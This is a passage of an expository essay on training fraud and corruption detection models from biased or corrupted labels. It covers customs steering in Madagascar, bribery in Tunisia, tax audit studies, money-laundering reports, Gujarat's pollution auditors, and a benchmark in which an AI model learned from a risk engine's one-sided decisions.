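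For the real Greek firms, the model estimated a miss rate of about 14%, with a plausible range of 3% to 28%, and about five remaining violators among the 513. These estimates partly depend on the authority's belief that its inspections succeed more often than they fail, which was built into the model's starting range for the miss rate. When the researchers hid one known violator at a time, the model ranked 35 of the 37 among the top 37 unconfirmed firms, but inspectors had been able to catch all of these violators.

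Better evidence came from outside the original labels. The authority had independently reinspected two of the six highest-ranked unconfirmed firms and found violations at both. It chose the other four for inspection. Two of those four had characteristics that suggested compliance but scored high because of their connections. Two confirmed cases are a small sample, but they test the model on violations missing from the original file.

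### Modelling the violation and its detection separately

Bourazas and colleagues would prefer a miss rate that varies with the effort inspectors put in. Jonathan Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) proposed a model that allows this. It has one equation for the probability F that a violation occurs and another for the probability D that an inspector detects it. A recorded violation requires both, so its probability is F × D, and the probability of a case without one is 1 − F × D. The method searches for the parameters that make the full set of records most likely.

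To separate the two, the method needs something that affects detection but not violation, or the reverse. The inspector's identity can do this when importers neither choose their inspector nor know in advance who it will be. Suppose two inspectors with similar caseloads have these recorded fraud rates:

| | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New importers | 24% | 12% |
| Established importers | 8% | 4% |

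Inspector 2 records half as much fraud as Inspector 1 for both kinds of importer, so Inspector 2 is half as likely to detect it. New importers have three times the recorded fraud rate of established ones under either inspector, so they commit fraud three times as often. The office learned both ratios without knowing whether any particular shipment was fraudulent.

The absolute rates of fraud and detection are harder to estimate. New importers might commit fraud 30% of the time, with Inspector 1 detecting 80% of it, or 60% of the time, with Inspector 1 detecting 40% of it, and both possibilities are consistent with the table. Feinstein's method determines the rates by assuming a particular mathematical form for the two equations, and the results can depend less on that assumption when the data cover a wide range of cases. An office could also determine the rates using outside evidence about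 how much fraud one inspector misses.

Feinstein applied the approach to American income-tax audits, accounting for differences in how much evasion examiners detect. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a version of it when estimating unpaid tax, to allow for income that even its research audits miss.

Collusion undermines the method in two ways. First, where certain brokers are repeatedly paired with certain inspectors, as in Madagascar's main port, an inspector's identity is also correlated with how risky the shipments are. Second, a bribed inspector may be strict with everyone except the clients who pay, so no single detection rate describes that inspector. A model with one rate per inspector would average the two kinds of behaviour and wrongly attribute part of the difference to the importers.

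### Suspicious-activity reports

Banks and insurers must file suspicious-activity reports with the authorities on customers they suspect of laundering money. Developers usually train laundering monitors on these reports because court-confirmed cases are rare. Regulators oversee the institutions that file the reports and can punish them for failing to do so, but an institution may lose a profitable customer by reporting.

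Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) note in *AMLGENTEX* that the reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. Each institution also sees only the transactions that pass through its own accounts, so an honest bank may find nothing odd about an account that is part of a chain across several banks. To study detection with known ground truth, they simulated 100,000 accounts, of which 1,850 took part in laundering. Detection got worse as they gave the models fewer labels, and it declined most for the methods that had gained most from using the links between accounts.

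Fear of punishment can lead institutions to report too much. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) cites a British review which found that institutions without clear feedback tend to file reports mainly to show that they comply. Over-reporting makes the "yes" labels unreliable too, and the correction for one-sided labels then makes estimates worse. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts, 100 of which launder money. It reports 50 of those and, to be safe, 450 innocent ones, so the recorded rate is 5%. An analyst who knows that the bank reports half of its launderers, and assumes that its reports are all correct, would divide 5% by 50% and conclude that 10% of accounts launder money, when the true figure is 1%.

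Goldar and colleagues trained models on claims to Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. The data held about 2.5 million legitimate claims from 850,000 customers, of which the researchers used at most one per customer. Only 148 claims counted as laundering, and in each the insurer had refused the claim and reported the customer. The insurer settles 99.9% of claims without investigation, and the researchers treated those as legitimate. Their best model was trained on all the insurer's fraud investigations. If investigators reviewed only the 2% to 6% of claims it ranked highest, they would see about 65% of the laundering cases. They would see 53% with a model trained on the laundering reports alone, and about 4% if they chose claims at random.

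These results measure how well the models predict the insurer's own reports. Public court records show no prosecution for money laundering in any of the 148 cases, and the authorities gave the insurer no systematic feedback. In one case, the investigator could have asked for bank statements covering the period when the customer acquired the goods, but considered this unnecessary. The insurer also used its internal code for unproven fraud more often over the years. Changes in investigators' priorities or staffing can cause such trends, so the researchers matched the dates of legitimate and suspicious claims to keep the model from using a claim's date to predict whether it was suspicious.

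Insurers have their own reasons to refuse fraudulent claims, and nothing here suggests that this one was protecting anyone. But a bank that earns fees from a money launderer has an incentive not to report them. If the bank never reports its most valuable clients, a model trained on its reports will learn to treat similar clients as safe, and a regulator who uses that model to check the bank will miss them too.

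### A risk engine's past decisions as labels

Automated systems also leave one-sided records, and an AI model that trains a monitor on them can repeat their omissions. This happened in *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a food delivery company in New York, gave AI models access to its records, and graded the models' actions against facts that only the simulator held.

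In one task, the AI model must decide which of 308 couriers to remove for stealing orders. The company's risk engine had warned all of them for the first time in the second half of the year but had not deactivated any. The longer version of the instructions explains the scheme and its economics. It adds that the engine's treatment of the couriers it warned in the first half shows what thieves and unlucky couriers look like.

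OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting, followed that advice. It labeled a courier from the first half a thief if the engine had deactivated the courier or staff had confirmed a theft. It then trained several kinds of model on those labels and tested them on later records it had held back. The models rated a courier labeled a thief above one without that label 93% of the time.

The engine's deactivations were nearly always right, but its inaction meant little:

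| First-half couriers | Total | Actual thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivated by the engine | 203 | 199 (98%) |
| Never deactivated | 456 | 254 (56%) |

The engine had caught 199 of 453 thieves, a reporting rate of 44%. By design, it had caught none of the 308 couriers in the task. GPT-6 Astra searched for thieves among them using models that had learned to treat most of the thieves the engine had missed earlier as honest. After applying cost thresholds and other rules, it removed one courier, who was not a target, and caught none of the 78 targets. In its written note, GPT-6 Astra called the labels proxies and said they did not prove intent, but it acted on them anyway.

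The shorter instructions leave out the scheme, its economics and the advice about the engine's history. Given these instructions, the same model at the same setting compared physical evidence about deliveries with the buildings they were meant for. It removed 65 couriers, none of them innocent. Forty were among the 78 targets, and the other 25 were wrongdoers of kinds the task did not ask for. Across 47 combinations of AI model and reasoning setting, the average score rose from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100 with the shorter instructions. Scores rose for 37 combinations, fell for six and stayed the same for four.

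Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that the longer instructions recommended the misleading labels and differed from the shorter ones in other ways. The comparison therefore shows how instructions can steer a model towards bad labels, but it doesn't show how often a model would choose them unprompted. It also provides no evidence that trained classifiers are worse than rules.

Dividing GPT-6 Astra's predictions by the 44% reporting rate would have raised every courier's score and perhaps led to more removals, but it would not have changed the couriers' ranking. The delivery evidence helped because it came from records that the engine's decisions had not affected.

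### Tax audits in Italy, the United States and Senegal

Tax offices face the problem of selective labels on a large scale. The Italian Revenue Agency audits only about 2% of the returns that sole traders file. Battaglini and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could choose better returns to audit, but most of the returns a model selects have never been audited, so there are no audit results to check its predictions against.

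The researchers used later audits as a partial substitute for the missing labels. The agency has five years to audit a return, and the return doesn't change in that time, so some returns that officials passed over in the first three years have audit results from the fourth or fifth. The researchers trained a model on 161,940 audited returns and tested it on 40,553 others. Within each local office, they removed the early audits for which the model predicted the least evasion and replaced them with an equal number of later audits for which it predicted the most.

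The 10% of early audits with the lowest predictions contributed only 3.1% of the evasion that early audits detected. Replacing them raised detected evasion by 39% and the amount that taxpayers promptly repaid by 29%. The researchers also made a more cautious estimate, in which replacing the weakest tenth with average audits raised detected evasion by 6.5% and repayments by 7.4%.

The larger estimate assumes that returns audited late resemble the ones a model would choose from the whole pool. Battaglini and colleagues argue that officials are unlikely to postpone promising cases on purpose, because the time limit may expire or the business may fail, and they found that late audits gave results broadly similar to early ones. This addresses only selection by officials who are trying to find evasion. If an official shields a taxpayer for all five years, that taxpayer's return appears in neither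 the early nor the late audits. If a bribed auditor does audit the taxpayer, the model learns from the low result that similar taxpayers are poor targets.

Random audits avoid the selection problem because officials don't pick the returns on suspicion, so the results also cover taxpayers whom officials would have ignored. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 72,000 random audits from an IRS research programme covering 2010 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing audits across the whole population. Models that predicted how much tax a person had underreported selected more people with high incomes and brought in more revenue than models that predicted only whether a person had underreported.

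Random selection doesn't make auditors more thorough or more honest, so a random audit can still produce a false "nothing found". Random audits also cover very few returns. Americans file roughly 150 million individual returns a year, so 72,000 audits over five years cover about one return in 10,000. If a corrupt official protected a group that filed 10,000 returns a year, the programme would examine about five of the group's returns over those five years, unless it sampled that group more heavily.

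In Senegal, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues ran a field test in which tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reports that audits chosen by the algorithm detected 89% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors and did not reduce corruption. Officials were also 18 percentage points less likely to carry them out. The researchers attribute the result to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the available data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

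The results from Italy and Senegal are less contradictory than they look. The Italian model drew on around 250 variables and many past audits, and it replaced only the weakest tenth of officials' choices. Senegal's algorithm applied simpler rules to newly digitised records and selected half of the programme's audits. It was also compared with inspectors who may have known which businesses were thriving, regardless of what those businesses reported on their tax returns.

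The Senegalese figure has its own labeling problem, because inspectors also carried out the audits that the algorithm chose. If they put less effort into those cases or settled more of them privately, detected evasion would have been lower, just as it would if the algorithm had chosen firms poorly. The 89% gap strongly suggests that inspectors' knowledge was useful, but it may not measure exactly how useful.

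### Keeping what officials know

Senegal's experience suggests that if a tax office distrusts its inspectors and lets a model choose which firms to audit, it can miss a great deal of evasion that the inspectors would have detected, without stopping bribery. Inspectors who no longer choose the firms still meet them, examine their books and write up the results, and can take a bribe at any of those stages.

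The official who knows which firms evade tax is best placed both to catch them and to sell them protection. He could have an excellent record on the audits he proposes and still leave out the firms that pay him. The tax office should therefore take his suspicions seriously, but not treat his failure to name a firm as evidence that it complies. For example, it could let him add firms to the audit list but not remove them. He could still nominate honest firms to extort money from them, so a nomination shouldn't count as a label either.

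The office can learn about the firms that officials leave out only by auditing some of them. This may reduce detected evasion only modestly. Suppose the office moves ten of every hundred audits to a random sample. If each of these detects 11% as much evasion as an audit that officials chose, as the Senegalese ratio implies, total detected evasion would fall by about 9%. The loss would be smaller if the office gave up its least promising audits, which in Italy accounted for only 3.1% of detected evasion. People whom the officials and firms can't influence would have to carry out the sampled audits, or the new labels could be contaminated like the old ones. The same people could also re-inspect cases that officials have already cleared.

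The office could then train its model on the results of those trusted audits, with the officials' risk ratings as one input among many. The model will use the ratings where they predict what the trusted auditors find. If officials rate a group of firms as safe but the auditors keep finding evasion, the model can learn to discount the ratings for that group. This requires enough trusted audits of the group, so the office should sample more heavily wherever its officials have found suspiciously little evasion.

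## Using random assignment to find compromised inspectors

More than 100 customs agencies use software that by default assigns import declarations to inspectors at random, adjusting for workload. This is meant to deter bribery, since a broker who can't predict who the inspector will be can't bribe them in advance. Random assignment also lets the office compare inspectors fairly, because they all see roughly the same mix of cargo.

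Inspectors' overall fraud totals may not reveal much, because a bribed inspector can be strict with everyone who doesn't pay. Suppose two inspectors at the hypothetical port each handle 500 declarations, 50 of them from favoured brokers. An honest inspector who catches 80% of fraud would record about 12 frauds by favoured brokers and 36 by others, while a bribed one would record one or two and the same 36. The totals are 48 and about 38, and two equally honest inspectors could easily differ by that much through luck. The gap between 12 and one or two is very unlikely to be luck, so the office should compare inspectors broker by broker.

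This comparison is unreliable if brokers can choose their inspectors, but their choices leave evidence, because a broker and a preferred inspector will be paired more often than chance would predict.

### Testing for excess pairings

Chalendard and colleagues built a test on this idea and applied it to Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Under official rules, each new declaration goes to the active inspector with the fewest pending. Fast inspectors therefore handle more declarations, but an inspector who clears 6% of the port's declarations should clear about 6% of each broker's. The excess share is the inspector's actual share of a broker's declarations minus this expected share.

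For example, if a broker files 200 declarations in half a year, this inspector should handle about 12 of them. The probability of handling more than 20 by chance is less than 1%. If the inspector actually handled 50, the actual share would be 25% and the excess share 19 percentage points.

The expected share is itself an estimate, so the researchers allowed for error in it. For each half-year, their test has five steps:

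1. Calculate each inspector's share of all declarations, with a 99% confidence interval.
2. Draw 1,000 possible sets of shares from within those intervals.
3. For each set, keep every broker's number of declarations fixed and simulate assigning them at random 10,000 times.
4. Check whether the number of declarations the inspector really handled for the broker is above the 99th percentile of the simulated numbers.
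5. Flag the pair if it is above that level in at least 99% of the 1,000 sets.

A typical half-year had about 690 possible pairs, so a simple 1% threshold could flag about seven of them by luck. The fifth step makes the test stricter, but the test still flagged 23 pairs on average. The researchers also tried it on two kinds of declaration for which brokers have little reason to choose an inspector. It flagged none of the declarations under tax-exempt customs regimes and 1% of those from a trusted-importer programme whose shipments nobody inspects. Luck therefore probably explains few of the 23 pairs.

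A second version of the test accounts for inspectors' work schedules. It estimates how likely each inspector is to receive a declaration, given the day of the week, the type of goods, their risk and the broker. If assignment is random, knowing the broker should not improve the prediction. The two versions gave nearly identical excess shares, with a correlation of 0.97.

### What the test found in Madagascar

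Customs collects almost half of Madagascar's tax revenue, most of it at the port of Toamasina. The port has about 16 inspectors, each of whom is responsible for some $17 million of tax a year and earns a salary of about $11,000. In a national survey, only 23% of inspectors said their colleagues act with integrity.

Chalendard and colleagues had records from January 2015 to November 2018 showing each declaration's broker, inspector, value, weight and tax, and whether the inspector recorded fraud. They also used container weights from the port's scales and the prices that exporting countries recorded for the same kinds of goods, neither of which the inspectors controlled.

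Until November 2017, flagged pairs accounted for 4,661 of the 45,058 declarations studied, or 10.3%. In a typical half-year, 10 of the 16 inspectors and 14 of 45 brokers were in at least one flagged pair. Most of the steering seems to have happened in the IT department, because the pattern already appeared in the computer's first assignments. The port manager reassigned 6% of declarations by hand, which made the pattern stronger. An outside auditor noticed that staff were using the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally used only for a few major changes a year.

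Declarations from pairs with a high excess share looked riskier before any inspector assessed them. For each 10-point rise in the excess share, the risk score was half a point higher on a nine-point scale and the tax rate was 3.1 percentage points higher. The declared price was also about 6% lower relative to the usual price for such goods.

Inspectors were nevertheless more lenient with the steered cargo. Among declarations with similar risk characteristics, a 10-point rise in the excess share made inspectors 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8%. They also cleared the goods about four hours faster. A model trained on these labels would tend to underrate the steered cargo. It wouldn't necessarily rank that cargo last, because the estimate adjusts for risk characteristics that would also raise the model's scores.

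Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the lost revenue was about 3% of the taxes the port collected. The average declaration from a flagged pair brought in $11,423, and they estimate that it would have brought in another $2,962 (26% more) without the favourable treatment. These rough calculations cover only this scheme and leave out any bribes that brokers paid to randomly assigned inspectors.

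In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. The inspector with the largest losses also collected about $6.5 million in tax, against an average of $4.8 million, because steering sent the most valuable declarations to inspectors in the scheme. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* notes that these high collections made the corrupt inspectors harder to catch. A model builder who trusted inspectors more when they collected more tax would also be misled, and would give the most weight to the most corrupt.

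### How the steering returned

After seeing the early results, the head of customs disciplined several inspectors or pressed them to retire, and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017, customs handed the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already helped it with risk analysis. GasyNet assigned declarations at random with its own software, and excess pairings fell almost to zero.

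They returned about four months later. IT staff had apparently found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of a new declaration. GasyNet couldn't randomise a declaration it had never received, so the old system could still send it to a chosen inspector. Over the following year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%, bypassed GasyNet this way.

Switching off the message affected every declaration filed during that time, so some of the 1,275 were probably innocent. But on average, the 1,275 faced higher taxes and had lower declared prices than the declarations GasyNet assigned. Many also went to the inspectors their brokers had used before the reform. Inspectors were especially lenient when a declaration had bypassed GasyNet and they had a high excess share for its broker. The researchers estimate that these declarations would have yielded more than twice as much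 tax without the scheme.

GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing its own daily list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. A model builder should make the same comparison, because a file containing only the declarations GasyNet assigned would omit the steered ones and so pass the excess-pairing test almost perfectly.

The reform raised tax revenue for the first few months, but the gain didn't last. According to Chalendard and colleagues, better IT systems eventually eliminated the manipulation.

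### Familiarity and specialisation

A broker and an inspector might meet often for innocent reasons. An inspector who knows a broker well may need less time to check the paperwork, or may have learned that the broker is honest. Chalendard and colleagues tested this by controlling for the number of declarations each pair had handled together over the previous six months. The estimated effect of the excess share on fraud labels stayed at about 2.8 percentage points. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the declarations were riskier to begin with.

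The period of outside assignment provides another test, because some pairs still met unusually often by chance. Those pairings showed no sign of riskier cargo or more lenient treatment. This is good evidence that frequent meetings alone had not caused the earlier pattern in clearance times. The evidence is weaker for fraud labels, because there were so few of these pairings that the margin of error still includes an effect as large as the original one.

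Specialisation could also produce frequent pairings, for example if certain inspectors handled all the textiles and certain brokers imported mostly textiles. Toamasina's inspectors had no formal specialities, but IT staff might have been sending goods to inspectors who were simply bad at judging them. The researchers therefore compared how the same inspector treated the same product at different excess shares. A higher share still went with lower declared prices and smaller upward corrections. The link with lost tax was no longer statistically significant, so specialisation may explain part of the loss.

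Evidence from Tunisia suggests that familiarity between inspectors and brokers may itself make corruption worse. *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade* (Leone, Grubman and Mbarek, 2022) studies a system in which a computer assigns customs officials to shipments at random. Officials still came to know traders, who play the same role as brokers, through repeated chance meetings. The more often a pair had dealt with each other, the more tax they evaded and the smaller the bribes were. The paper's explanation is that trust reduces the risk of breaking the law together. Labels from an office with few inspectors could therefore get worse over time even if nobody interfered with the assignment.

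### When nearly every inspector takes part

The excess-pairing test works only if brokers care which inspector gets their declaration. Chalendard and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the manager runs a cartel and sets the price of a bribe for everyone. Brokers would then have no reason to steer declarations to particular inspectors, so the test would find nothing even if corruption were universal, and comparing inspectors' findings would also fail.

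Leone and colleagues found something closer to this in Tunisia. They recruited 18 traders to report the tax owed, the tax paid and any bribe in surveys soon after their shipments cleared. The surveys covered 1,968 shipments between November 2019 and June 2021, but the main analysis uses only those from 2021. 57% of transactions involved a bribe, and evasion averaged 13% of the tax owed on a shipment.

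In about 53% of transactions, the trader both paid a bribe and evaded tax. Only about 4% involved a bribe without evasion, the pattern extortion would produce. Many of the traders who bribed to avoid taxes or rules said they avoided them by misreporting weight or value. The customs file would then contain a false figure that an official had knowingly accepted.

The traders may not be typical, because the researchers found some through colleagues' introductions and ten traders supplied most of the data. Traders might also hide bribes, which would make the true rate higher. But if more than half of transactions involve bribes under random assignment, an excess-pairing test of that port would probably find little.

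Random assignment also let Leone and colleagues compare types of official. Officials were 1.6 percentage points more likely to take a bribe for each additional decade of age, and women and men were equally likely to take one. The age difference did not persist when the researchers compared officials handling the same trader's shipments. So a model builder couldn't pick out the honest labelers among these officials by age or sex.

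A corrupt port needs a check by someone outside it. Duarte's *Patronage Hierarchies, Corruption, and Tax Collection* uses such a check in a study of about 300,000 shipments inspected by Paraguayan customs. It identifies likely patronage hires (people who owed their jobs to party loyalty) from the timing of appointments relative to political cycles. It then examines inspectors and port administrators together, since administrators are supposed to monitor inspectors.

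When both were patronage hires, the inspectors detected less fraud and more often missed fraud that headquarters audits later found. They also departed more often from the required random assignment, and their shipments produced about 11% less tax. Their fraud detection fell further when the port was busy, which Duarte attributes to heavy workloads making low effort harder to notice. These inspectors may be corrupt, unskilled or not trying very hard, but in any case the headquarters audits show that their "no fraud" labels are less reliable.

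Auditors who concentrated on ports they already distrusted, though, would find more missed fraud there even if inspectors everywhere were equally careless. So headquarters would need some random audits to measure each group's reporting rate.

### Training a model on labels from suspect pairs

A model builder could use these results to drop, replace or give less weight to suspect labels. The suggestions that follow are inferences, because these studies measured corruption and patronage and did not test ways of training a model.

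Suppose half the inspectors at the hypothetical port take bribes from the favoured brokers and record only 10% of those brokers' fraud. The honest half record 80%. As before, the true fraud rate is 30% for favoured brokers and 10% for the others. Half the favoured brokers' 1,000 declarations go to bribed inspectors. With random assignment, both halves have a fraud rate of 30%. If the brokers instead steer fraudulent declarations to the bribed inspectors, assume that the half those inspectors receive has a fraud rate of 50% and the other half has a rate of 10%.

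| Fraud rate in the training data | Random assignment | Steered assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured brokers, all labels | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| Favoured brokers, suspect labels at half weight | 17% | 7% |
| Favoured brokers, suspect labels dropped | 24% | 8% |
| Other brokers | 8% | 8% |

With random assignment, dropping the suspect labels works well. The favoured brokers' rate rises to 24%, which is what honest inspectors would have recorded for all of those brokers' cargo. If the builder isn't sure that a pair is corrupt, they can give its labels half weight, which reduces the damage if the suspicion is right and keeps some useful data if it is wrong.

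When declarations are steered to compromised inspectors, dropping those inspectors' labels only makes the favoured brokers look as safe as everyone else. Honest inspectors saw only those brokers' cleaner cargo, so the remaining labels are correct but unrepresentative. This is more likely after a positive result, because the test detects steering and the steered declarations in Madagascar were riskier than the rest. One inspector there reported never having handled some brokers' declarations, even after seven months.

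Training only on inspectors with no flagged pairs has the same weakness. In Toamasina, it would have left about six of the 16 inspectors in a typical half-year, and they would have seen little of the steered cargo. It would also have removed many of the most experienced staff. Among 20 inspectors who answered the researchers' survey, those with more excess pairings were much more likely to say they knew which firms were the most fraudulent.

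If the builder drops a pair's labels, it should drop both the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels. A bribed inspector might have recorded two frauds among 50 declarations from a broker. Removing only the 48 "no fraud" labels would leave just the two frauds, and the model might learn to predict fraud every time it sees that broker. The builder could instead keep the two frauds, mark the other 48 declarations as unknown, and use a method designed for one-sided labels. The method would have to allow for a lower reporting rate in this pair than in others.

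Changing all 48 to "fraud" would be a mistake. In the earlier example of a broker with 200 declarations, the inspector handled 50 when random assignment would have given about 12, so perhaps a dozen of the 50 arrived without steering, and the test can't identify which. Some of the steered declarations may also be honest, since a broker might pay for faster clearance.

Evidence the inspector doesn't control can justify changing individual labels. If the port's scales weigh a full container at 14 tonnes and the declaration says 10, the declared weight is probably wrong, whatever the inspector recorded. Export prices can also reveal undervalued goods, but less reliably, because an exporter can issue a false invoice and two products in the same customs category may differ in quality. A builder could also train the model to predict these gaps in weight and price, and use inspectors' labels only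 for frauds that leave no gap.

The most useful training data from Madagascar might be the 16,461 declarations that GasyNet assigned at random. Nearly all brokers who tried to steer declarations before the reform would have had some cargo go to inspectors they hadn't chosen. The builder should treat the 1,275 declarations that bypassed GasyNet as missing and assume they were riskier than average. An inspector can still accept a bribe after a random assignment, so the labels from the randomly assigned declarations would also need checking against outside evidence.

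Brokers may adapt if they learn that flagged pairs lose their influence on the model. Suppose the broker with 200 declarations bribes five inspectors, each of whom would normally handle 12. If each handles 18 instead, no single pair exceeds the 20 that chance might produce, but the group handles 90 declarations instead of the expected 60. An office could detect this by testing groups of inspectors as well as pairs, though testing so many possible groups would produce more false alarms.

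A randomised field trial in Paraguay may show how well a model works in such a setting. Duarte and three colleagues have been testing a machine-learning algorithm that predicts import tax evasion. IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* gives the project's end date as 30 September 2026, and Duarte's *Research* list describes the team's paper as still in preparation.

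Paraguay would also be a good place to test the suggestions above. Researchers could train one model on all the inspectors' labels and another that gives less weight to labels from patronage inspectors under patronage administrators. They could then compare how well the two models predict what headquarters finds in a random sample of shipments.

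## Checking a sample of labels and changing the labeler's incentives

The most direct way to learn what the hypothetical port's bribed inspectors are hiding is to open some of the containers again. The inspectors cleared 970 of the favoured brokers' 1,000 declarations, and the director doesn't know that 270 of those 970 were fraudulent. Suppose a team that the brokers cannot influence picks 200 of the 970 at random and thoroughly searches their containers.

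The team should find about 56 frauds, or 28% of the sample. In 95% of such samples, the share will be within about 6 percentage points of the truth. The usual formula for this margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the share of frauds and n is the number of searches. Applying 28% to all 970 cleared declarations gives about 272 hidden frauds. Adding the 30 recorded ones gives 302 out of 1,000, so the office recovers the true rate of 30%, with a range of roughly 24% to 36%.

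The ordinary brokers need a re-check too, because inspectors also miss some of their fraud.

| | Favoured brokers | Other brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared declarations | 970 | 8,280 |
| Frauds among them | 270 | 180 |
| Declarations searched again | 200 | 200 |
| Frauds the team should find | about 56 | about 4 |
| Estimated fraud rate, including recorded frauds | 30% | 10% |

With 400 searches, the office can correct a ranking that 10,000 labels got backwards. The margin of error depends mainly on the number of searches, so a port a hundred times larger would also need about 200 per group. Matching that precision for each of 50 brokers, however, would take 10,000 searches. The office also has to sample the favoured brokers separately. If it drew 200 containers from everything the inspectors had cleared, only about 21 would belong to favoured brokers, and the margin of error for that group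 would be 19 points.

### Correcting the training labels

The simplest correction is to change the label from 0 to 0.28 on the 770 favoured declarations that nobody searched again. Training then treats each one as having a 28% chance of being fraudulent. This gets the group's average right, but a container of smuggled shoes has the same label as a container of honestly declared rice, so the model learns which brokers are risky but not which of their shipments to open.

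Alternatively, the office could drop those 770 declarations and let each searched one stand for 970/200, or 4.85, cleared declarations. The 56 frauds then count as 272, the same total as before. Because these labels belong to real frauds, the model can learn that the favoured brokers mostly cheat on shoes, if that is the case. But it has only 56 such examples, each heavily weighted, so a few chance finds could mislead it.

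The office could also use the re-check only to estimate the reporting rate, which is 30/302, or about 10%, and put a miss rate of 90% into the loss correction described earlier. This would give the 30 recorded frauds much more weight in training. It works if they resemble the hidden ones, but a bribed inspector may have recorded only the crudest frauds, and the model would then learn to look for more of those.

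### How a re-check can fail

Brokers who bribe inspectors may try to bribe the team as well. If the team reported only a tenth of the frauds it found, the office would estimate a rate of about 6% for the favoured brokers. It would again wrongly rank them as the safest group, and the audit would appear to confirm the ranking. A partly corrupt or careless team does less harm, because the estimate for the favoured brokers stays above the ordinary brokers' 10% as long as the team reports more than about 26% of the hidden frauds.

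The sample can also stop being random even if no one bribes the team. Suppose the inspectors hurry the favoured brokers' fraudulent cargo through, and half of it leaves the port before the team picks its containers. The team would then find fraud in 16% of what remains, and the office would estimate a rate of 19%.

A team that opens the containers it suspects makes the opposite error. It might find fraud in 60% of the containers it opens, but applying that figure to all 970 would double the estimated rate. The team can still use its suspicions to set each container's chance of selection, as long as it does so in advance and gives every container some chance. A container with twice the usual chance of selection then counts half as much in the estimate.

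Inspectors who hear about the re-checks may start to report honestly. Their new labels would improve, but the miss rate the team measures would then understate the miss rate in the old labels. An office that wants to repair its old records should therefore keep the first round of re-checks secret.

### Learning from an honest minority

Untrusted labels can reduce the number of trusted ones the office needs. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant assume that at least a fraction α of the data is honest and that the honest points resemble each other. The rest can be anything, including data designed to deceive.

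When α is below one half, no algorithm can always tell which answer is right. Imagine a larger port with 100 inspectors who each see a similar mix of cargo. Thirty are honest and find every fraud, and they record a fraud rate of 30% for the favoured brokers. A ring of 35 inspectors works for those brokers and records 3%. Another ring of 35 works for the brokers' competitors and records 60%. The inspectors within each group agree with each other, and the honest group is the smallest.

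But there can be at most three such groups if each must contain at least 30% of the inspectors, and at most 1/α if each must contain at least a fraction α. The algorithm returns a list of about 1/α candidate answers, at least one of which is close to what the honest data support. The groups in this example are easy to find by eye, but the algorithm also works when each answer consists of hundreds of numbers and honest records vary by chance.

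The team could choose from the list by searching 50 random declarations from the favoured brokers. It should find about 15 frauds if the honest inspectors are right, one or two if the brokers' ring is right, and 30 if the competitors' ring is right. Each candidate also includes estimates for every other broker, so the same 50 searches can answer questions that would otherwise need a separate sample for each broker. However, the searches must cover cases on which the candidates disagree.

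The method recovers only what honest labelers saw, so if brokers steer their worst cargo away from those labelers, even the best candidate on the list will be too favourable to the brokers.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Re-checks can also lead labelers to label more accurately in the first place, if they know about the re-checks and stand to lose something by mislabeling. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, so the overseen actor is the labeler's customer. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many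 of them and made up the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges, which never audit plants of this class, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

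Towards the end, the colleges also visited some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' reporting rate was therefore at most 12%, close to the 10% imagined for the port's bribed inspectors. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because plants knew the date of an audit and could run more cleanly that day. But 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, and plants could hardly have hit that range so reliably.

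Across all pollutants, auditors the plants had hired falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more pollution at plants under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. This also suggests that a model builder shouldn't give each labeler a single reliability score, because a labeler's honesty can depend on the contract.

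Plants under the new terms also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave plants slightly above the limit little to fear from an accurate label. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it.

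The researchers tested the changes as a package and can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomize its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faces back-checks but still depends on plants for work has a reason to be lenient, and one who receives higher pay without back-checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately.

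Even under the new terms, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, so the labels remained selective. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over a longer period if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Information and monitoring in Madagascar

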